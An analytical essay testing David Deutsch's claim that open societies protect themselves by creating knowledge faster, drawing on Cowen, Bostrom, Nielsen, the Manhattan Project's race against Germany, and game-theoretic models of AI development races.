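Tyler Cowen doubts that creating knowledge faster will protect good actors. In a 2022 interview with Deutsch, Dwarkesh Patel summarized Deutsch's view as a race that the safety technologies of open societies will win against the disruptive technologies of closed ones. Patel then recalled Cowen's reply that destroying is much cheaper than building. He asked Deutsch what will happen when a bomb costs $60,000, or when somebody makes a mistake like those of the Cold War.

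In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2020 interview, Patel told Cowen that free societies would find ways to stop their enemies faster than the enemies could find ways to kill everyone. Cowen originally called this "possibly true", and said he would bet against some future Nazi power having better bombs than ours. He was more worried about "some wacky general or an insane president", or a false alarm about incoming missiles. A general can launch weapons his country has already built without discovering anything new. Cowen accepts most of the claim that free societies discover things faster, but doubts that this will save us.

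Deutsch replied that civilisation has grown safer throughout its history. He said the nuclear accidents of the Cold War could have caused vast suffering but could not have ended civilisation. He doubted that people could end it today even if they tried, because there would be survivors, who would resolve never to do such a thing again. He conceded that we are mostly handling our enemies badly, though not badly enough to threaten our existence.

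In a later conversation with Patel, Cowen also called the risk of extinction quite low, but he saw a high risk of a retreat to a chaotic, medieval way of life with far fewer people. They disagree more about what would happen next. When Patel pointed out in *Tyler Cowen*, an interview about talent and collapse, that people had escaped from feudalism before, Cowen answered that humans made hardly any progress for hundreds of thousands of years and that nobody knows why.

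Deutsch has reason to take this seriously. By his own account, every earlier period in which criticism flourished soon ended, so he cannot assume that survivors would start another. And if a war killed a billion people, a lead in knowledge would not have protected them, whatever the survivors later built.

### What destruction costs

Cowen has asked more than once what the world would be like if a nuclear weapon cost $50,000. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) happens to give the same figure for the energy in a small one. An explosion equal to a thousand tons of TNT releases about 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Large bombs cost less than this for their size. An American B83 cost $4.9 million in 1996, or about $8,000 per thousand tons of TNT in 2023 money. Destruction doesn't have to be expensive, and small groups lack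 nuclear weapons mainly because the material is very hard to make and a few governments control it.

But Cowen is comparing the cost of destroying something with the cost of building it, whereas the offence-defence balance compares the cost or difficulty of attacking with that of defending. A match costs almost nothing and can burn down a house that took a year to build, yet most houses never burn down. We deal with this danger through fire-resistant materials, building codes and alarms. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) notes that nobody deals with it by trying to make matches safe. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, nearly 2% of its economic output.

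A rich society can therefore live with a very cheap means of destruction if it is willing to pay for defences. This supports Deutsch's view that safety requires wealth as well as knowledge. However, the comparison with fire understates the danger in one respect, because attackers, unlike fires, can study defences and look for gaps.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a country with a small army cannot guard its whole border, so an equally small army can invade through a gap. If both armies keep growing, the defender will eventually have enough soldiers to close every gap.

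They made a similar argument about flaws in software, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have a chance p of finding any given one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can exploit the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so the average number it can exploit is:

100 × p × (1 − p)

If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can exploit 9 flaws. That number rises to 25 if each side finds half, then falls to 9 at 90% and 1 at 99%. Better tools for finding flaws, including AI, could therefore make the program less safe for a while and much safer in the end.

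In this example the defender gains from progress even though it is no faster than the attacker. Deutsch could use this to argue that defence has the long-run advantage. But the defender has to get through the dangerous middle period first, and an attacker may need only one remaining flaw.

### What a record of survival can tell us

Deutsch argued that we have grown safer, citing plagues that killed a third or more of the people they reached and a time about 70,000 years ago when our ancestors nearly died out. He also repeated his point about asteroids.

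The main objection is that only survivors can look back on such a record. Imagine 1,000 civilisations on different planets, each with a 50% chance of destroying itself in any century. After ten centuries, about one will be left. Its historians will report that their civilisation has survived every danger so far, but historians on a safe planet would report the same thing. Our survival so far is therefore very weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

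This objection applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. A plague that kills a third of the population leaves many survivors who can record it, so the decline of such plagues is evidence of progress. So is the fall in violence between individuals over the past four centuries. Nielsen finds this fall striking because science greatly increased what one person could do over the same period. He says a common explanation is that people became better at cooperating and built better institutions. If that is right, the knowledge that made us safer was partly knowledge of how to live together, which is close to what Deutsch means by the values of an open society.

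The objection also doesn't apply to Deutsch's point about asteroids, which depends on knowing how we could deflect one, not on our having been lucky so far. But asteroids and plagues are natural dangers, so we can learn less from them about the dangers that people create, which have grown much larger since 1945.

The record of war is harder to interpret. Cowen told Patel that Steven Pinker's data on the decline of violence fit another pattern equally well, in which major wars come less often but each is worse than the last. He also estimated, half jokingly, that civilisation has another 700 or 800 years before a war ends it. If the average wait is 800 years, the risk is about 1 in 800 a year, which gives a 90% chance of getting through the first 80 years after 1945 without such a war. Surviving those 80 years is therefore almost as likely if Cowen's estimate is right as if there is no danger.

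We can learn more from near misses, because people survive to describe them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, cites a study of such incidents that put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union avoiding nuclear war at less than 50%. Bostrom adds that other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think a nuclear war was always very unlikely. These estimates differ so much that we cannot tell from the Cold War whether the risk was low or we were lucky.

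### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks luck rather than care has kept us from drawing a black ball so far.

Other people's inventions have already destroyed some societies. Bostrom gives the example of the ships and weapons that Europeans brought to the Americas and Australia. Deutsch mentioned the disappearance of our cousin species as a sign of how dangerous the past was, but Bostrom thinks our own species' better technology probably helped to drive one of them, the Neanderthals, extinct.

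The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it says that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
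- The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The kind of nuclear war that Deutsch expects civilisation to survive could easily be that bad. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

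Bostrom's main illustration is a case in which a good actor discovers a weapon first and everyone is still in danger. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction during a walk in London in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly.

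When Patel asked about threats to civilisation, Deutsch brought up the urn and said, "I don't think it's like that". He argued that every white ball we draw reduces the number of black balls left. He added that this is not a law of nature and that the next ball could still be black.

Bostrom's own account allows for this reply, since he says that a vulnerability can close when people develop affordable protection against it. Nielsen points out that a pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm one that is already immune. The colour of a ball can therefore depend on which balls we have already drawn.

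Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, of which ten are black. If we draw 100 balls, we have about a 65% chance of getting at least one black ball, and if we keep drawing, we will certainly get one eventually. Suppose instead that Deutsch is right, and every ten white balls we draw remove one black ball from the urn. After 100 draws no black balls are left and we are permanently safe, but we have about a 44% chance of drawing one before then. Faster knowledge would then greatly reduce the long-run risk, but the near future may still not be safe.

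His reply also assumes that white balls do not bring black ones with them. Bostrom suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. For example, machines that make DNA to order are useful in medicine but may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic.

Some black balls could cause a catastrophe without a bad actor. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. During the Manhattan Project, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was not in that calculation instead. Being ahead of one's enemies does not protect against such mistakes, although a habit of checking each other's work might.

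Bostrom's remedies are also hard to reconcile with an open society. He argues that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance could protect us against black balls in general. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software scans for suspicious behaviour. He admits that people under such surveillance might become guarded and conventional, and that it could help a tyrant stay in power. If good actors learn faster because of free criticism, protecting themselves in this way could remove that advantage.

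### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably find one eventually if science continues under our present institutions. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technology we had. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to avoid the research that leads to it.

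Nielsen describes an imaginary planet where such a recipe exists but nobody suspects it. The air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and the sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. But once they understand enough chemistry, one of them could set the sand alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire would spread across the planet. For most of their history, the inhabitants were safe only because they didn't know how to start such a fire.

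We can infer little from our survival so far about weapons that only a more advanced science could find. Nielsen thinks the argument that anything so easy would already have wiped us out applies to some extent to accidents of nature, but not to people who know what they are doing. Even over billions of years, natural processes have produced by chance only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can look in the right place.

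The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, made a more general argument in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?". In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he said that useful and harmful techniques are so close together everywhere that we can never "separate the lions from the lambs". He also argued that the more useful a technique could be, the more it can destabilise the world. He blamed the crisis on the speed of progress. Societies could once absorb new technologies by spreading over a larger area, but the latest ones affected the whole planet.

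Von Neumann still thought our species would probably come through, as it had before, after some trouble. He said there was no cure for progress, and that the only safety lay in day-to-day judgement and a long series of small, correct decisions. This is quite close to Deutsch's faith in error correction. But people can only correct a mistake if they survive it, and von Neumann saw that some mistakes now affect everyone at once.

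### Counting the exposed years

Suppose a discovery in an open society makes a new kind of attack possible. Attackers can use it after a copying lag of L years, and the society needs P years to put protection in place, counting from the same discovery. The number of years in which attackers have the method and the society has no protection is:

exposed years = P − L, or zero if L is greater than P

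If the lag is 3 years and protection takes 5, the society is exposed for 2 years. If it learns twice as fast, protection takes 2.5 years and is ready six months before the attackers are, so the protection claim is true in this case.

But the society may have become faster by being more open, and its enemies can read what it publishes. If openness also cuts the copying lag from 3 years to 1, the society is exposed for 1.5 years. This is only slightly less than before, because openness has taken 2.5 years off the time to protection but also 2 years off the lag. If the original lag had been 4 years and openness still cut it to 1, the exposure would have risen from 1 year to 1.5.

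Doubling the speed of research may not halve the time to protection. Suppose inventing a defence takes 2 of the 5 years and installing it takes 3. Doing the research twice as fast saves only one year, and with a 3-year lag the society is still exposed for a year. Nielsen expects this to be a common problem, because many defences require changes across a whole society, which happen at the speed of institutions rather than technology.

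An open society also struggles to keep the copying lag long. If 100 laboratories know a dangerous secret and each has only a 2% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will do so is 87%. One person's bad judgement can release a secret even if everyone shares the same good aims, a problem that Bostrom and two colleagues have called the "unilateralist's curse". In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland believed that secrecy let the people who ran the weapons programme carry on without public scrutiny. This respectable argument for free criticism also gave him a reason to publish facts about a bomb.

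All this assumes that the good actors make the discovery. If the attackers make it, the copying lag is zero and the society is exposed from the day the method works until protection is in place. This might happen only rarely if good actors make ten times as many discoveries, but a single case may be enough to cause a disaster.

### A small chance, repeated

The number of possible attackers matters as well as their speed. Suppose 1,000 groups are capable of a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting one in any given year. If they act independently, the yearly chance of at least one attempt is:

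1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Now suppose good actors invent a defence that stops 99% of attempts. Each group then has a 1 in a million chance of succeeding in any year, and the yearly chance that any of them succeeds is only about 0.1%. Over a century, however, the 1,000 groups have 100,000 chances between them, so the risk is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The defence is extremely valuable, because without it a successful attack within the century would be almost certain. But it still leaves a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, which few people would call safe. To reduce the risk to 1%, the defence would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

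Deutsch could object that an inventive society would not use the same defence for a hundred years. Suppose the share of attempts that get through starts at 1% and halves every decade. The risk is then about 2% over the first century and hardly rises after that, however long civilisation lasts. This is the best argument for his optimism. Cowen's argument that a small yearly risk adds up works only if the risk does not keep falling.

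But if the technology also gets cheaper, more groups will be able to use it. If their number doubles every decade, the growth cancels out the improvement in defence, and the risk returns to about 9.5% a century. Lasting safety requires defences to improve faster than the ability to attack spreads. The speed claim does not show whether they will, because it is about how fast good and bad actors make discoveries, not how fast discoveries spread.

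The assumption that the groups act independently may be too optimistic. Bostrom expects one attack with a new weapon to give other people the idea. But it would also alert the police.

We could try to reduce the number of people who want to attack. Halving the number of groups in this example would roughly halve the risk, but Bostrom thinks that in reality it might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon will be. Persuading 500 of 1,000 would-be attackers to stop would hardly help if any one of them could devastate civilisation, and it would be unnecessary if doing so took a million.

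### Choosing what to discover first

If overall speed does not guarantee protection, good actors could try to change the order in which discoveries arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. In the example of the 3-year lag and the 5-year wait for protection, a society that started its defence work two years before the dangerous discovery would have no exposed years, even if its scientists worked no faster.

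Bostrom gives examples of how to apply the idea. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making nuclear weapons easier to build. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks, better air filters, and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

Scientists sometimes say that if they don't develop a technology, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that a scientist whose work doesn't change when a discovery happens is wasting time and money and should stop for that reason. If the work does bring the discovery forward, it matters whether a defence is ready. Bringing it forward by even a month could be important if every month without a defence is dangerous.

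Deutsch is closer to this position than his dislike of moratoria suggests. He told Patel that work on laboratory security might come first, and called it part of the same experiment, like checking that the hoses don't leak before pumping chemicals through them. He agreed that stopping some research until the laboratories met a certain standard could be reasonable in principle. But he was very suspicious of making every laboratory stop and meet the same criterion, because he suspected that stopping would be unnecessary and the criterion would be the wrong one.

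The biggest problem for this approach is von Neumann's point that useful and harmful techniques can't be separated. Quantum mechanics helped give us modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons, and Nielsen finds it hard to see how we could have had the benefits without the dangers. Similarly, doctors who use a virus to deliver gene therapy want it to get past the patient's immune system, and someone trying to cause a pandemic would want the same thing. Nielsen concludes that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can be used for both good and harm.

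This objection is strongest against attempts to steer basic research. In 1933, the year Szilard thought of the chain reaction, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". If the leading expert on the nucleus could not foresee nuclear power, a committee would probably have done no better. Popper's argument that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge leads to the same conclusion.

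The objection weakens as research gets closer to a finished technology. Nobody in 1920 could have separated the good uses of nuclear physics from the bad ones, but it is easy to tell an air filter from a bomb. We also don't need to predict a particular threat to prepare for it. Clean indoor air would protect people against many airborne diseases, including ones that do not exist yet, and would give an attacker very little help.

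However, perhaps nobody has enough reason to pay for such defences. A person who helps to stop an epidemic protects millions of strangers and can't charge them for it, so Nielsen expects markets to provide too little protection. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, much as a carbon tax charges for emissions. Fast progress driven by profit could otherwise produce dangers faster than defences.

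Another limit, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that differential development can gain us time but cannot make us safe from a weapon that remains much easier to use than to stop. A country that holds back its own dangerous research also gains less time if its rivals continue theirs.

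## Whether the claim justifies racing for a decisive technology

If a country holds back dangerous research while its rivals continue, a rival may get a decisive weapon first. Fear of this is the main reason people accept the racing claim, which says that good actors should develop powerful technology as fast as they can, or at least first. Deutsch has not made this claim, but the speed and protection claims seem to lead to it. If good actors learn faster, they can win a race, and if a lead protects them, they will be safe once they have won.

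That would show only that good actors can race successfully. To show that they should, the argument needs four more premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology anyway.
2. Being first matters.
3. Rivals would misuse the technology.
4. Racing does not make the good side worse or more careless.

A country could win a race to a weapon that nobody else would have built, and end up less safe than if it had never started.

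*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects a prisoner's dilemma argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at almost any mental task). According to this argument, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gains an advantage if the other holds back and avoids falling behind if the other races. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. The paper rejects the argument partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If that is right, a country cannot treat its rival's decision as fixed, although the first premise requires it to.

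### Moratoria and "decades of leeway"

Deutsch's main objection to moratoria, as he told Walker, is that bad actors will ignore them if doing so would give them a military advantage. But he accepts secrecy for weapons research, and he told Patel that he accepts some pauses to make laboratories safer.

Pinker suggested another way to avoid a weapon without relying on anyone to obey a ban. Some technologies appear only if a government decides to spend a fortune on them, and governments can choose not to. He asked whether anyone would have built the atomic bomb without a war against the Nazis, and whether 100 civilisations on 100 planets would all have built one at our stage of development. He also imagined weapons that nobody has funded, such as explosives placed in deep ocean faults to cause tsunamis. If some country had built them, we might now think they were inevitable too.

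Deutsch agreed that nobody was likely to have built the bomb by 1945 without the war. But physicists already knew how much energy uranium contains, so he thought the secret would have got out by 2023. Countries like North Korea would probably have nuclear weapons by now, and would be much more dangerous if the West had none. Pinker wondered whether later bombs were cheaper only because somebody had paid for the first. Deutsch replied that the lack of that investment would have delayed other countries by only "a fixed and finite amount".

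Deutsch also argued that once the good guys have weapons of mass destruction, "it gives us decades of leeway" to suppress hostile states. He reasoned that attacking America with biological weapons would be pointless, because America could reply with nuclear ones.

But if decades of leeway are valuable, a few decades without any nuclear weapons would have been valuable too. Deutsch could answer that the delay might have ended with a bad actor getting the bomb first. That is a good answer if the good side would not have noticed its rival's project or could not have caught up, but it is weaker for anyone who believes that good actors learn faster.

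The Cold War also gives little support to the second premise. The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years, so most of the leeway came from having the bomb, not from having it first. The Soviet Union built its enormous biological weapons programme while thousands of American nuclear weapons were aimed at the country. Deterrence may have stopped the Soviets from using biological weapons, but not from developing them. Deutsch rightly limits his argument to states, since a terrorist group has no cities to threaten.

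### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project is a good test of the four premises because many of its scientists believed they were in this kind of race. When President Roosevelt approved the first American uranium research in 1939, he agreed that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up", according to historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces how the fear of a German bomb rose and fell. The fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German project and simply assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones. His warning also helped him get more support for his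 work. That summer the Americans moved from research to building factories, and around the same time the Germans decided not to.

Compton was wrong, but the gamble was reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it gave the work low priority, which nobody in Chicago could have known. The claim that good actors create knowledge faster would not have been a good reason to relax, since it is little help in predicting who will develop a particular weapon first.

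The evidence changed over the next two years. The British had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German project was making no progress, partly because they could easily account for Heisenberg's movements. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but said he could not disregard the possibility until someone had explained away the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

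Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that they were probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that they *had been* in one. Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies and searched German laboratories. In November he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring.

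His caution is understandable, because failing to find a bomb project does not prove that none exists. But Wellerstein points out that a German bomb was so unacceptable that even a small chance of one could justify almost anything. Nobody on the Manhattan Project had agreed beforehand, as Popper would have wanted, on what evidence would end the race.

### Carrying on without a race

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. At a dinner in March 1944, he was shocked to hear Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat left on Christmas Eve. The New York Review of Books reports that he decided to leave because he learned that Germany had no large bomb project, not because of Groves's remark. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he told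 the historian Martin Sherwin that the head of the British team had given him this news in October 1944. The date, which is before Goudsmit's report, surprised Sherwin, but British intelligence had reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

He seems to have been the only scientist who left for this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalls asking others why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

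The leaders had further reasons to continue. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's record of a conversation in March 1945, in which he and a senior War Department official agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but that they still had to go ahead. Groves had also warned that holding back from using the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

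A month later, Groves gave Stimson a version of the racing claim that did not mention Germany. He wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer" and world peace much more likely.

Japan was not a rival in this race. Byers notes that project scientists knew it lacked the resources to make a bomb. Yet in May 1943 a committee overseeing the project already discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. It preferred Japan to Germany as a target because the Japanese would be less likely to learn anything from a bomb that failed to explode. Arjun Makhijani thinks this discussion was only speculative. When he told Hans Bethe about it many years later, Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, was amazed. The bombs dropped in August 1945 killed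 well over 100,000 people, mostly civilians. Historians still disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered soon without them, but the original argument for racing could not justify using them.

The project also damaged the habits that are supposed to make good actors faster. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that the accusations were false, but the chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In Chicago, when young scientists wanted to discuss the bomb's consequences, the army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway. When a group of senior scientists there recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area, the government classified their report as top secret.

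None of this slowed the physics much. Scientists could still tell each other that a calculation was wrong, but they could not openly ask whether the project was still justified. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because a race can suppress criticism of the race itself while leaving technical criticism intact. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that an AI race encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

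### Bohr's offer

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who joined the project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, thought its leaders should use their lead differently. In *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), he published a memorandum he had given Roosevelt in the summer of 1944. It warned that without an agreement to control the new materials, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". The project had turned out to be smaller than expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the materials, so other countries would be able to follow.

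Bohr believed that only an international agreement could prevent a secret arms race, and that the countries would have to open their industries and military preparations to each other. He argued that inspection could work because making bomb materials required a special kind of effort that would be hard to hide. He wanted the side with the lead to make the first offer early. If it waited until the bomb was ready and other countries had started work, its offer might look like an attempt at coercion.

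On this view, good actors should use a lead to seek an agreement before the lead disappears. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a secret note in which they refused to tell the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). So few people knew about the note that when Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. Stimson had to ask the British for one, according to the State Department's notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

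It is hard to know whether Bohr's plan would have worked. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so an offer would have given away less than Churchill feared. But Stalin would have had to let foreign inspectors into a very closed society. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in 1946, although by then the United States had used the bomb and proposed to keep its own weapons until the controls were in place.

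Bohr has some later support. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits a Soviet colleague, Evgeny Velikhov, with opening Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. He argues that this helped end the nuclear arms race. But Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the rest of Soviet society at the same time, so the episode is weak evidence of what Stalin would have done.

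### How a close race rewards carelessness

The Manhattan Project is only one case. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. According to the paper, the model also applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is:

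score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its rival has 0.3. If the rival takes no precautions, its score is 0.3. The leader can then choose a safety level just below 0.6 and win, but the chance of disaster is still about 40%. If the rival's capability is 0.85, the leader must lower its safety level to about 0.05 to win, and the chance of disaster rises to about 95%.

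Whether the rival would really give up all precautions depends on how much it hates to lose. The model calls this enmity, *e*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. When enmity is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader settles on this level of safety:

s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. To catch up, the rival would have to reduce its own safety to 0.3, so its expected payoff would be 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so its expected payoff is also 0.3. The rival therefore gains nothing by reducing its safety to catch up.

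This puts the third and fourth premises in conflict. The worse it would be for a rival to win, the stronger the reason to race. But if both sides dread the other's victory, each will risk a disaster to prevent it. A leader with a lead of 0.6 can be completely safe when enmity is 0.6 or lower, but not when it is 1.

Information matters too. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill matters more compared with skimping on safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these results:

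| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

In the last case, raising the number of teams from two to five increases the chance of disaster to 67%. Knowledge is dangerous here because teams cut back on safety when they discover that the race is close. This seems to count against Bohr's openness, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement. Ignorance had the opposite effect in the real race against Germany, where Groves had a reason to keep going because he did not know how far behind the Germans were.

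The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. If people who check each other's work also save time by finding mistakes early, as Deutsch's view implies, good actors can be both faster and safer than the model suggests. But some precautions, such as waiting a year for a defence to be ready, cause a delay that checking each other's work can't shorten.

In more recent models, racing can persist even when it is extremely dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two players each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe player's chance of losing everything is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe. Two racing players in this range could both do better by stopping together, but neither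 gains by stopping alone. Above 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an even bleaker result, in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a disaster would ruin both sides, and each expects the other to build the technology just as dangerously, the risk seems the same whoever goes first, so each side ignores it and thinks only about winning. This reasoning depends on the first premise. If one side's restraint might delay the other or make it more careful, restraint could lower the risk, and each side has a reason to take the risk into account.

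### The faster side has less reason to hurry

The speed claim supports the racing claim least when the good side's lead is largest, because good actors who are sure that they are much faster than their rivals have little need to rush. If they are five years ahead, they could spend four years on precautions, or on an offer like Bohr's, and still be first. If they are only a month ahead, they have no time to spare, but then their speed has not given them much of an advantage.

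Groves forecast that the Soviets might need nearly 20 years to build an atomic bomb. If he believed this, he had reason to think the United States could spend several years seeking an agreement with very little risk. In fact, the Soviets tested their first bomb four years after the United States did.

His mistake also suggests the best reply to the puzzle, which is that good actors never know how long their lead is. They may be ahead in science as a whole but behind on one weapon, or a spy may be about to shorten the copying lag. This uncertainty is a good reason to do enough research to learn whether a weapon is possible, and to watch rivals. It is a weaker reason to build the weapon as fast as possible, because building it may also speed up the rival. The Soviet project, for example, stayed small until Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work.

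A faster side could instead prepare to build the weapon and start only if a rival does. That requires it to notice the rival's effort in time. The British managed this with the German bomb project, but Western governments largely missed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Deutsch attributes the speed of good actors to criticism. If he is right, they have the most to lose from a race that makes criticism harder. A defender of racing might reply that good actors are ahead only because they hurry, and will lose their lead if they relax. That may be true of some races, but it is a different theory from Deutsch's.

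The case for racing is therefore strongest when a dangerous rival is probably already building the technology, the race looks close, and haste is unlikely to cause a disaster by itself. The Americans saw the atomic bomb in roughly this way in 1942. By the end of 1944 there was no German bomb to beat, so the people running the project needed a new reason to continue.

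## The competition over AI

Many people now see the competition between the United States and China in AI much as Americans saw the race for the atomic bomb in 1942. The comparison fails in two ways. Haste is riskier with AI, because a badly built system might cause a disaster whoever owns it. It is also less clear who the good side is, because the leading developers are private companies that accuse each other of recklessness.

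### From building fast to building defences

The investor Marc Andreessen comes closest to making all three claims. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that AI would speed up science, medicine and economic growth. He accepted that criminals would use it, but answered that existing laws cover their crimes and that governments and companies should use AI to strengthen their defences. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI, so the West should let its companies build as fast as they could. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published a few months later, lists Deutsch among its "patron saints", though Deutsch is more willing than Andreessen to let some discoveries wait until others have been made.

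Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, based his argument more on numbers than on speed. He said in 2023 that if a malicious person could build a dangerous AI, much larger and richer groups of well-meaning people could build AI systems to stop it, as police stop criminals. He also wanted companies to publish their models so that more people could use and improve them. His argument is plausible for attacks that take a lot of time or many helpers. But having many well-meaning AI users doesn't protect a hospital if nobody updates its computers.

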